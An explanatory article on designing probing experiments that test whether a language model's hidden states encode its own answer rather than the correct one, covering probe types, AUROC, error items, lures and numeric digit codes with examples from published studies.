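# Designing tasks that show whether a language model's hidden states encode its own answer

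## What does it mean to probe a model for its own answer?

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal activations carry. A researcher records the activations while the network processes a set of inputs, then trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property from them. If the probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that property. Early probes predicted linguistic properties. Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), cites two 2015 papers as perhaps the first examples. Both trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio introduced the "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that classes were easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. Researchers have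 since used probes on large language models to predict the answer that the model is about to give.

Probing for a model's own answer raises a problem that probing for parts of speech does not. Just before the model answers, its activations may also contain information about the numbers or names in the question, the question's difficulty, and the correct answer, which a capable model will give on most questions anyway. A probe can score well by detecting any of these instead of the model's own answer.

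### From a prompt to a hidden state

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. The tokenizer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, splits numbers into digits, so the prompt "327+471=" becomes eight tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through 26 layers. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer, so this prompt yields 8 × 26 = 208 hidden states.

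Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to what was there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

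$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state once attention has made its contribution. Because layers add to the vector, information from early on can persist in it, including information for which later layers have no use.

Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the state at the first "3" cannot reflect the 471 that follows, while the state at "=" can reflect the whole problem. The model converts the last layer's state at "=" into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to determine the next token, which will be "7" if the model is going to answer 798. It then appends that token and repeats the process for the next digit. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, read the state at the equals sign, the last position before the answer begins.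 *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024) also takes its states from operator tokens and avoids the numbers, since the state at a number contains that number and would bias the probe.

### One experiment, step by step

Sun and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to add pairs of three-digit numbers whose sum was below 1,000. The prompt included two worked examples, and the model wrote out each addition in a fixed format. The researchers saved the hidden state at the equals sign after every layer and recorded what the model wrote next. They focused on the hundreds digit, which is the first token of the answer. In about 320,000 sums, the model made 3,329 mistakes, and all but one had the wrong hundreds digit.

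The model got about 99% of the sums right, so a random sample of questions would have included few wrong answers. The researchers instead selected up to 100 questions for each hundreds digit the model produced, from 2 to 9, with a mixture of right and wrong answers. This gave 800 questions in all. They then gave each saved state a label, which is what the probe must predict. In their first experiment, the label was the digit the model had written.

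A separate probe for each of the 26 layers was trained on 70% of the questions and tested on the remaining 30%. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the language model's. The held-out questions matter because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training set. A subtler problem is that information can leak from the training set to the test set when an experiment takes many states from one response, since those states resemble each other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four, so that no probe is tested on a response used to train it.

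The last step is to compare the probe's accuracy with chance. With eight equally common digits, a constant guess would be right about one time in eight. The best probes of Sun and colleagues recovered the model's digit about 92% of the time in the last four or five layers, so something in the state is clearly correlated with the digit. But a constant guess is a weak baseline. Belinkov describes a stricter one, the same probe trained on the states of a model with randomised weights, and notes that a probe can recover a good deal even from random features. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which uses probes to predict tokens that the model will write later, compares them with a baseline that uses only how often each token occurs.

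### Three labels for the same state

The same procedure can be used with different labels, and the choice of labels determines what a success would mean. Here are three sums with invented model answers, the last of which is wrong. All the digit labels refer to the hundreds digit.

| Question | Model's answer | Own-answer label | Correct-answer label | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 327+471 | 798 | 7 | 7 | right |
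| 652+185 | 837 | 8 | 8 | right |
| 415+268 | 783 | 7 | 6 | wrong |

An own-answer probe learns from the digits that the model wrote. It tests whether the state already contains what the model is going to output, so it should give 7 on the third sum. A correct-answer probe learns from the true digits and should give 6 there, whatever the model writes. The first two sums can't distinguish the probes because both have the same target, which is why questions that the model gets wrong are such important evidence.

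A correctness probe has only two possible outputs, right or wrong, and it could be perfect even if the hidden state held no trace of a specific answer, such as 6 or 7. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) make the labels for such a probe by comparing the model's answers with the benchmark's key. They record 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and leave out refusals. These labels are specific to one model, since another model may fail on different questions. Own-answer labels are also specific to one model, but correct-answer labels come from the key alone and are the same for every model.

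### Three kinds of probe

Write $h$ for the hidden state. The simplest probe is a linear regression, which treats the digit as a quantity:

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b.$$

A linear regression probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and rounds the sum to the nearest whole number. This works only if the digits lie in order along a single direction in the space of hidden states.

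A multi-class logistic probe drops that requirement. It has a separate weight vector $w_i$ for each digit $i$ and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(w_i^\top h + b_i)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top h + b_j)}.$$

The prediction is the digit with the highest probability. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the true label, so a mistake made with high confidence increases the loss more than one made with low confidence. With two classes, the formula reduces to a single weight vector and a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

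A one-hidden-layer probe puts an intermediate step between the state and the scores:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \left[ W_2^\top\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1^\top h + b_1) + b_2 \right]_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This non-linearity lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no weighted sum could detect. Sun and colleagues used a probe with 512 intermediate units.

In their experiment, the regression probe failed at every layer, while the logistic and one-hidden-layer probes both did well. They had found that the states for different digits form clusters arranged roughly in a circle, and another probe, designed to read an angle, matched the two successful probes with far fewer weights. The regression probe failed because of this circular arrangement. Anyone who had tried only that probe would have wrongly concluded that the states did not encode the answer.

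This is the case for a more flexible probe: it finds information that a simpler one misses. The risk is that it does the work itself. If the state at "=" still holds 327 and 471, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to add them and output 7 without drawing on anything that the model has computed. Barez and colleagues separate a property that is computable from a state from one that the state encodes, and a flexible probe blurs the two. It can also memorise. The one-hidden-layer probe has more than 512 weights for each number in the hidden state, and Sun and colleagues had 560 questions to train it on. (Control tasks, which give the probe random labels, measure how much it can learn by rote.)

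Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Belinkov reports one group's argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a state holds, while several others recommend linear probes. A simple probe seems the better default for studying the model's own answer, because the claim being tested is that the model has already arrived at that answer. If a probe can do three-digit addition itself, its success is poor evidence for that claim.

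### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test questions on which the probe's prediction matches the label. It suits digits, which form many classes of similar size, but is misleading when one class dominates. Gemma 2 2B answered 98.6% of the three-digit sums correctly in the two-example setting, so a correctness probe that always predicted "right" would have an accuracy of 98.6% on unselected sums without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Sun and colleagues avoided this by balancing right and wrong answers, which lowers the accuracy of a constant guess to 50%.

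The other remedy is to report AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. Most probes produce a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a case counts as positive. As that threshold moves, the ROC curve plots the share of positive cases the probe catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. AUROC equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose right answers are the positive cases, and a probe gives two right answers the scores 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe that gives every case the same score gets 0.5, even if one class is much larger than the other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports AUROC because only 17% of the cases were positive for one of its models.

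AUROC does not show what produced the ranking. *HARISSA* (2026) uses correctness probes to decide which size of model should handle a query. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a probe on the state before the model had written anything reached an AUROC of 0.63, and a probe on the state after the answer reached 0.83. The earlier state reflects only the question, so the 0.63 can come from how hard the question is for this model, with no particular answer involved.

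A high score on either measure also does not establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing as measuring whether information is available in a state. Evidence that the model uses the information requires an intervention such as patching, in which the researcher replaces part of the state and observes whether the output changes.

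### Why read an answer from the inside

The most practical motive is to catch errors. Sun and colleagues applied a correctness probe to the steps of addition word problems and prompted the model to redo any step the probe flagged. The probe flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best prompt wording, the model fixed 11.8% of the wrong steps and left all the correct ones intact, so detection worked much better than repair. Judging the visible text can also predict correctness better than probing hidden states. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe used the first 48 tokens of a response, before it stated any answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.758, but a language model fine-tuned to judge the visible text did better.

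Another reason to probe for a model's own answer is to check its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that it writes before it answers. If the answer is already settled when the writing starts, the reasoning may not reflect what decided it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They built an own-answer probe by labelling the hidden state just before the reasoning with the answer that the model gave at the end of it. The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 for every model on questions about anachronisms and about social norms, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning also tended to improve accuracy most on logical deduction, which fits the idea that the model works out much of its answer to these questions as it writes.

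Hidden states can also encode knowledge that the model's output does not show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge of a fact by taking pairs of answers to one question, one correct and one incorrect, and counting how often the correct one scores higher. Because both answers are to the same question, its difficulty cannot produce the ranking. The paper compares scores from a linear correctness probe on the hidden states with scores based on the model's output probabilities, for about 1,700 questions and three models. The probe ranked the answers better in every model, with an average relative advantage of 40%, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

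## Why are mistakes informative, and why do mistakes of a different kind tell more?

A capable model answers most questions correctly, so a probe trained on the model's own answers could succeed by reading the correct answer instead. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this is a real danger. The researchers took only the trials on which a model had picked a wrong candidate and trained a linear probe to predict the correct one from the final layer. In one condition the probe was right 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, so the correct answer was often still readable just before the model gave a different one.

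### How much the two answers overlap

Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly. A probe that reads only the correct answer, and reads it perfectly, will match the model's own answer on those 950 questions and on none of the other 50, so it scores 95% when the labels are the model's own answers. A probe that reads the model's own answer, but with some noise, might match it on 93% of all questions and so score lower. On the 50 questions the model got wrong, the first probe would score 0% and the second about 93%.

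The same reasoning works for any accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the model gets right. Let $s_R$ be the share of those questions on which the probe's prediction matches the model's own answer, and $s_E$ the same share for error items. The overall score is

$$S = a\,s_R + (1-a)\,s_E.$$

A perfect reader of the correct answer has $s_R = 1$ and $s_E = 0$, so its score equals the model's accuracy, $a$. A perfect reader of the model's own answer scores 1. The gap between their scores is $1-a$, which is 30 percentage points if the model is right 70% of the time, 5 points at 95% and 1 point at 99%. On error items, the gap is 100 points however accurate the model is.

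The formula also shows what an overall score can establish when a paper reports nothing else. Because $s_R$ can't exceed 1,

$$s_E \ge \frac{S-a}{1-a}.$$

A probe's score is nearly impossible to interpret without the model's accuracy on the same questions. Suppose a probe correctly predicts the model's answer on 92% of questions. If the model is right on 60% of them, the probe must predict at least 80% of the model's wrong answers. If the model is right on 95%, the probe could score 92% without predicting any of the wrong answers.

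When the model answers wrongly, the probe's prediction is worth scoring against both the model's answer and the correct one. Where many answers are possible, the probe may predict either of these or some third answer, and missing the model's answer by predicting the correct one is a very different result from missing at random. True-or-false questions have no third answer, so one number is enough. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to imitate a truthful and an error-prone speaker, and computed AUROC only on statements that the two would label differently. A score of 1 means that the probe's scores perfectly match the true labels, and 0 means that they perfectly match the error-prone speaker's labels.

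With true-or-false questions, though, a flexible probe can match the model's wrong answer without finding that answer in the state. If the state contains the correct answer, "true", and some sign that the question is too hard for the model, the probe can combine the two and output "false". This shortcut mostly disappears when there are many possible answers, because knowing that the model will be wrong isn't enough to predict which wrong answer it will give.

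Error items are also scarce, which limits precision. With 50 of them, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish 90% from 0% but not 55% from 45%. To collect 200 error items, a researcher needs about 4,000 questions if the model is right 95% of the time and 20,000 if it is right 99% of the time.

The scarcity of mistakes also affects training. Mallen and Belrose point out that if a probe trains only on questions where the two labels agree, it could learn either one. Adding a few error items to the training set doesn't do much to settle which. If they make up 5% of the examples, a probe that has learned the correct answer mispredicts the model's answer on only one example in twenty, and it may keep predicting the correct answer if that is easier to read from the hidden state. Such a probe would fail on the error items even if the state did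 contain the model's own answer. The training set therefore needs a much larger share of mistakes than the model naturally makes.

### Errors of size and errors of kind

Scoring the items a model gets wrong separately helps only if the probe can tell the model's answer from the correct one. For example, if a crate holds 240 apples and 60 are bad, how many are good? The correct answer is 180. A model that answers 178 has made an error of size. A model that answers 300 has made an error of kind, because it added instead of subtracting. Answering 60, a number copied from the question, would also be an error of kind.

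Errors of size cause trouble first in how researchers measure success. For numerical answers they often report the share of variance in the label that a probe's predictions explain. Suppose that the model's own answer is the correct answer plus an error, and that the error is independent of the correct answer. If the correct answers have standard deviation $\sigma_c$ and the errors $\sigma_e$, the correct answer explains

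$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

of the variance in the model's own answers. In an illustrative case with $\sigma_c = 250$ and $\sigma_e = 10$, this is 62,500 / 62,600, or 99.8%. A probe that reads only the correct answer would look almost perfect with own-answer labels, even though the model might have got every question wrong. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 250, the correct answer explains only 50%, and a probe that scores well above this must have found something else.

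Rare errors are even less informative when they are also small. If the model errs on 5% of the questions, and those errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 250, the correct answer explains about 95% of the variance in the model's answers. If the standard deviation is 10, the correct answer explains more than 99.99%.

One could look only at error items and see whether the probe's prediction lies nearer to the model's answer or to the correct one. How well this works depends on the probe's noise. Suppose the probe reads the model's own answer with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two answers lie a distance $d$ apart. The nearer candidate is the wrong choice only if the noise carries the prediction more than half way towards the correct answer, so the chance of choosing rightly is

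$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an illustrative probe with a noise of 20:

| Distance between the two answers | Chance that the nearer candidate is the right choice |
|---|---|
| 5 (such as 352 and 357) | 55% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 40 | 84% |
| 100 | over 99% |

At a distance of 10, it takes about 100 error items to put the expected 60% two standard errors above 50%. At a distance of 100, ten items would normally be enough. Each near miss is weak evidence, but a researcher with thousands of them could still get a clear result.

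However, more data will not remove a bias. If a model always answers 10 too low, a regression probe that reads only the correct answer can use its constant term to subtract 10 and match the model's answers exactly. Larger errors don't prevent this, since the probe could also learn to add 100 for a model that always answers 100 too high. To prevent it, the mistakes have to depend on something other than the correct answer, or occur on some questions and not on others. The answer 300 to the apple question meets this condition, because nobody can work it out from 180 alone.

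### Forecasts: the model's or merely good ones?

When a model forecasts a series of numbers, its errors are mostly in size rather than in kind, so forecasting is a demanding test of whether a probe reads the model's own answer. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for a model's forecast in its hidden states before it had written any digits. They gave Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, series of 3 to 40 comma-separated numbers from sine waves, other curves and random noise. For each series, they joined the states of the last eight layers at the final comma into one vector of 32,768 numbers.

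They then had the model continue each series 100 times and trained probes to predict the mean and median of the continuations. Another probe predicted the greedy forecast, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable next token. Each probe had one part that classified the order of magnitude and another that predicted the value at that scale.

The probes identified the order of magnitude of the forecasts with over 90% accuracy on a combined set of about 66,000 series, where forecasts ranged from thousandths to thousands. Piskorz and colleagues measured finer precision on a smaller set with values between −1 and 1, where the probe predicted the model's mean forecast with a mean squared error of 0.006. Predicting the series average instead gave an error of 0.035, and predicting the last value gave 0.087.

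These probes had the right labels, since they learned from the model's own forecasts, but there are problems with the comparisons. Piskorz and colleagues give no baseline for the order of magnitude, much of which is visible in the input because a series of numbers in the hundreds will usually continue in the hundreds. The average and the last value are also weak baselines, because neither can follow a wave. Any sensible forecast might beat them at predicting the model's output, provided the model also forecasts sensibly.

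Measured against the number that actually came next, the model's mean forecast had a squared error of 0.0555, the probe had 0.0562, and a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, had 0.0717. The paper does not report how closely the Gaussian process predicts the *model's* forecast, and the published figures allow only a rough bound. The square roots of these errors behave like distances, so the model is 0.236 from the truth and the Gaussian process is 0.268. The distance between their two forecasts can be anything from the difference of those numbers to their sum, which means a squared error between about 0.001 and 0.25. The probe's squared error against the model's forecast, 0.006, is well inside that range. The published figures therefore do not rule out that a curve-fitting method with no access to the hidden states predicts the model's forecast just as well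 as the probe does.

Error items may be lacking even though the model almost never predicts the next number exactly. Piskorz and colleagues added noise to many of the series, and some were pure noise, so much of the next value was unpredictable and no hidden state could contain that part. The model's own forecast therefore needs to be distinguished from the best forecast anyone could make from the series, and the model may have stayed close to that forecast almost everywhere.

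The appendices extend the result but don't close this gap. For four other models, the squared errors were 0.007 to 0.009 for the mean forecast, against 0.042 to 0.048 for the series average. Further tests compare probe designs and layers. None of these tests uses a probe trained on the raw series or on the true next value, or selects series on which the model's forecast differs from a good one. Piskorz and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the spread of the model's forecasts, and the probe's 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's sampled continuations. The calibration is impressive, but a noisier series should widen the spread of any reasonable forecast, so the same doubt applies.

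The probes may miss some of what is peculiar to the model. They did worse on the greedy forecast, with a squared error of 0.015, and the probe trained to imitate that forecast came slightly closer to the actual next value (0.0652) than the forecast itself did (0.0668). A probe that captured the sensible part of the forecast but lost some of its quirks would produce this pattern. The difference is tiny, though, and it goes the other way for the mean. Piskorz and colleagues instead attribute the worse result on the greedy forecast to its depending more on token-by-token decoding than on the model's predictive distribution.

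There are theoretical reasons to expect a good forecast in the state. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, start from the idea of a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary $s$ of the series so far that is as useful for predicting the next item as the whole series:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n})).$$

The state of a perfect predictor must contain a summary of the statistics relevant to its forecast. Linear probes recovered such statistics from small transformers trained on sequences from known distributions. We should therefore expect to find a readable forecast in any model that predicts well. A perfect predictor's own forecast would also be the best forecast, so there would be no way to tell the two apart.

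The model's forecast and the true continuation differ clearly only where the model forecasts badly in a recognisable way. For example, it might continue a straight line where a wave is about to turn. On such series, one could check whether the probe's prediction follows the model's line or the wave. The test would then rely on mistakes of a different kind. The other obvious control would be to train the same probe on the raw numbers.

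### When a near miss is far away

So far, distance has meant distance on the number line. But a probe takes vectors as input, and two numbers that are close in value don't necessarily have similar vectors.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from models' mistakes. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and they report that a wrong answer is more likely to be 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When they gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. A model that added quantities with a little noise would miss by small amounts instead.

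They then trained a probe for each digit of a number that the model had just read. The probe maps the hidden state to a point on a circle, where digit $t$ has the coordinates

$$\left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right].$$

These probes got every digit right for 91% of unseen numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. The states came from numbers in the input, so this doesn't directly establish how a model encodes an answer it hasn't written yet. But Sun and colleagues found a similar circle for the hundreds digit just before the model wrote a sum.

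On such a circle, digits $k$ steps apart lie at a distance of $2\sin(\pi k/10)$, which is 0.62 for one step and 2 for five. If each digit has its own circle of the same size, the distances between some pairs of numbers look like this (the arithmetic is illustrative):

| Correct answer and wrong answer | Difference in value | Digits that differ | Distance in the digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 and 457 | 100 | 1 | 0.62 |
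| 399 and 400 | 1 | 3 | 1.07 |
| 357 and 352 | 5 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 357 and 802 | 445 | 3 | 3.46 |

Numerical closeness has little to do with how hard it is for a probe to distinguish a wrong answer from the correct one. An answer that is 100 too high is the hardest of these to distinguish, while 352 for 357, a typical near miss, is fairly easy.

Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses this code by moving one digit of a number to the opposite side of its circle, so that 375 should become 325, while the model answered a question of the form "375 + 0 =". The output was exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close to it in about half. Interventions that treated the value as a single direction gave the exact result less than 1% of the time. The digit code seems to have some effect on the output, but the success rate is modest, so the model may also use other codes,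 as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

Other researchers do find codes based on value, including Zhu, Dai and Sui in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2025). In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear probe on Mistral-7B recovers the logarithm of a number almost perfectly on one synthetic dataset. A number estimated from an accurate logarithm can still have the wrong last digits, so this result is compatible with a separate digit code.

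Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, goes further and argues that magnitude dominates. In his measurements, differences in log magnitude explain 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between hidden states, and digit count explains 8% to 15%. Two things weaken this as evidence against Levy and Geva. Digit count is how many digits a number has, but their code concerns which digits those are. Also, most of the 26 numbers he used were single digits or round numbers such as 30 or 200, which make a digit code hard to detect.

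It seems most likely that models judge how near two numbers are by a mixture of their values and their digits. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Distance in log value explained about 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance (the number of characters one has to change) explained about 21%, and the two together explained 73%. They also built triplets in which the number closer in value is further in edit distance. For example, 231 differs from 331 by one digit but is 100 lower, while 357 differs from 331 by two digits but is only 26 higher.

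Language models also use periodic codes for numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes based on sine waves can read numbers from six models in three families, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model it examines. A code with period 5 represents 352 and 357 identically. But a probe cannot always use a period that is present. One network in *Convergent Evolution* had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer but separated the ten classes far less well.

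Given this disagreement, the safest wrong answers are far from the correct one in value and differ from it in every digit, such as 802 when the correct answer is 357. Suppose a probe reads each digit of the model's answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine digits at random. If the model's answer and the correct answer differ in one digit, choosing whichever matches more of the probe's digits identifies the model's answer 83% of the time, with ties broken at random. If they differ in all three digits, this rises to 96%.

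Measuring nearness is more direct than assuming it. On questions the model answers correctly, a researcher can record which answers the probe confuses with each other, then choose error items whose two answers it rarely confuses. This can matter even for single digits. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) found that when a probe misread a digit copied from the question, its guess was no closer to the true digit than a random guess. If digits were represented in a circle, one would expect the probe's wrong guesses to be closer than that.

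### Lures in the question

When a model makes a mistake of a different kind, its wrong answer often appears in the question, a weakness that near misses usually lack. If a model answers 60 to the apple question, a probe that outputs 60 may have read the model's answer or the number of bad apples. The mistake is systematic because the question contains a number that misleads the model, so a researcher who collects systematic mistakes will collect many with this ambiguity.

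Merin made sets of ten prompts that differed only in one digit and subtracted the average hidden state of each set, which removes everything the ten have in common. He tested Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs its layers several times, at the last token before the answer, where researchers usually look for the answer. A probe on what remained could read the digit with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.97. It could also read a number in an added sentence that had nothing to do with the problem (0.78 to 0.97), and a similar probe could read a colour word there (0.99 to 1.00).

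How well a standard probe can exploit such traces depends on how varied the questions are. Without the subtraction, Merin's standard probes read the copied digit with an accuracy of only 0.12 to 0.27 on varied word problems, where chance is 0.10. On bare additions, which differ only in their numbers, a standard probe read both operands almost perfectly. So lures are most dangerous when every question follows the same template. Many probing experiments use a single template because it makes questions easy to generate.

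The remedy is to include questions with the same kind of lure on which the model is right. In the apple example, these would be other subtraction problems that mention the smaller number just as prominently, but where the model subtracts correctly. Here is how often an ideal probe of each type would match the model's own answer:

| What the probe reads | Model gives the lure | Lure is present, model is right |
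|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 100% | 100% |
| The correct answer | 0% | 100% |
| The lure | 100% | 0% |

Only a probe that reads the model's own answer scores high in both columns. A high score in the first column shows that the probe isn't reporting the correct answer, but a probe that reports the smaller number in the question would get the same score. The lure should also appear in the same position and wording in both groups. Otherwise a probe could learn from the wording when to report the lure and when to report the correct answer.

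A lure can be harder to spot than a number copied from the question. The answer 300 doesn't appear in the apple question, but a flexible probe could get it by adding 240 and 60. One check is to train the same probe on the question's numbers alone. If that probe predicts the model's mistakes equally well, the hidden states have added nothing to the prediction.

### Errors without a rule

Choosing random mistakes would avoid lures. A model that guesses may give an answer far from the correct one in both value and digits, with no trace of it in the question. But then there may be nothing stable for the probe to learn.

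Part of the randomness can come from sampling. Suppose a model gives one answer with a probability of 60% and another with 40% on every question. If the label is a single sampled answer, even a probe that knows these probabilities exactly will match it only 60% of the time, because the researcher recorded the state before the model sampled the answer. Using the most probable answer as the label avoids this, and so does averaging many samples, as Piskorz and colleagues did. Neither helps much when the top answers are almost equally likely. If the top two have probabilities of 21% and 20%, a trivial change in wording could swap them, and a probe might fail to identify the more probable one even though the state represents both clearly.

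Mistakes that follow a consistent wrong rule are more useful than random ones because they recur. If a model adds in many problems where it should subtract, the training set will contain many examples of that mistake, and the probe can learn how the hidden state encodes the resulting answers. Researchers can then test the probe on new problems with different numbers. When the mistakes are random, the probe has to learn mainly from correct answers, and it will succeed on wrong ones only if the model encodes both in the same way. If the probe fails, the state may not contain the model's answer, or it may just encode wrong answers differently.

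Mallen and Belrose built this requirement into their fine-tuned models, whose wrong answers had to differ systematically from the right ones and could not be negations or random noise. When a model makes mistakes on its own, researchers can ask each question in several wordings and keep the questions that repeatedly get the same wrong answer.

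## Can the model's answer and the correct answer be read from the same state?

When a model answers a question wrong, an own-answer probe and a correct-answer probe should give different predictions, and each can be right about its own target. Sun and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B. From the hidden state just before the model wrote a wrong sum, one probe could usually read the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and another could usually read the digit it should have written. The first result is unsurprising in the last few layers, because the model gets its next digit from the last layer's state. The second is harder to explain, because the state might contain the right sum or the probe might work it out from other information there.

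### What the balanced set shows

Sun and colleagues chose their 800 sums so that Gemma had got about half of them wrong. The mistakes they included were all in the hundreds digit, so the two probes had different targets on every error item. The own-answer probes matched the model's digit on about 92% of the sums, which gives a lower bound for error items of

$$s_E \ge \frac{0.92 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.84.$$

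The probes must therefore have predicted at least 84% of the model's wrong digits, and about 92% if they did equally well on right and wrong answers. Without the balancing, the same accuracy would have set no lower bound. Because the test set had only 240 sums, the 92% has a standard error of just under 2 points, and the 84% bound has twice that.

Sun and colleagues then trained the same probes on the same states with the correct digits as labels. Accuracy again rose with depth and passed 90% in the deeper layers, so these probes recovered the correct digit on at least 80% of the error items. If the probes for the model's own answer fail on at most 16% of the error items and the probes for the correct answer fail on at most 20%, both succeed on at least 64%. The true share may well be higher, but the paper gives only overall accuracies. Results were similar for subtraction, for numbers with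 up to five digits, and for Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

### Reading a digit as an angle

The logistic, one-hidden-layer and angle-reading probes all succeeded at both tasks. The angle-reading probe, which Sun and colleagues call a circular probe, has two weight vectors. Each produces one coordinate, and the probe converts the angle of the resulting point into a digit:

$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(w_1^\top h,\ w_2^\top h), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}.$$

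The function atan2 converts a point's two coordinates into an angle, here between 0 and 360 degrees. Each digit takes up 36 degrees, so the probe reads an angle of 252 degrees as a 7.

The plain regression probe has only one weight vector, so it measures position along only one direction. If ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle, 3 and 7 have the same position along the line through 0 and 5, and so do 1 and 9, 2 and 8, and 4 and 6. Turning the line changes which digits get confused but never puts all ten in order. The logistic probe avoids this problem because it gives each digit its own weight vector, and each point on a circle is the furthest out in its own direction.

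### Detecting errors in sums and word problems

If both digits are readable, comparing them should reveal mistakes. Sun and colleagues built five error detectors. Three used separately trained probes for the model's own answer and the correct answer, and flagged an error when the two disagreed. The fourth used a pair of circular probes trained together and measured the difference between their angles. The fifth was an ordinary correctness probe with one hidden layer. Most detectors were over 90% accurate in the model's later layers, and the best came close to 95%.

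The researchers also tested word problems. They took addition-only problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, put in new numbers between 100 and 999, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as good as detectors trained on the steps themselves. This suggests that Gemma represents the numbers similarly in both settings.

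When Gemma could write its reasoning freely, the best probes trained on bare sums read its own digit with 87% accuracy and the correct digit with 69%. Half of these steps were errors, so accuracy on the errors alone was at least 74% for the model's own digit and 38% for the correct one. The circular probe was less accurate on this text, at 66% for the model's own digit, so a circle describes bare sums better than ordinary text.

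### How far off were the wrong sums?

The hundreds digit was wrong in nearly all of Gemma's 3,329 mistakes, the tens digit in 66% of them and the ones digit in 16%. Sun and colleagues don't report how far the answers were from the right ones, and that can't be worked out from these counts. If the right sum is 698, the answers 798 and 708 both have the wrong hundreds digit, but 798 is off by 100 and 708 by 10. Still, the ones digit was right in 84% of the mistakes, so those answers were off by a multiple of 10. At least 18% of the mistakes had only the hundreds digit wrong, so they were off by a multiple of 100. One wrong answer that the paper prints in full, 2,745 for 2,645 in a word problem, is off by 100.

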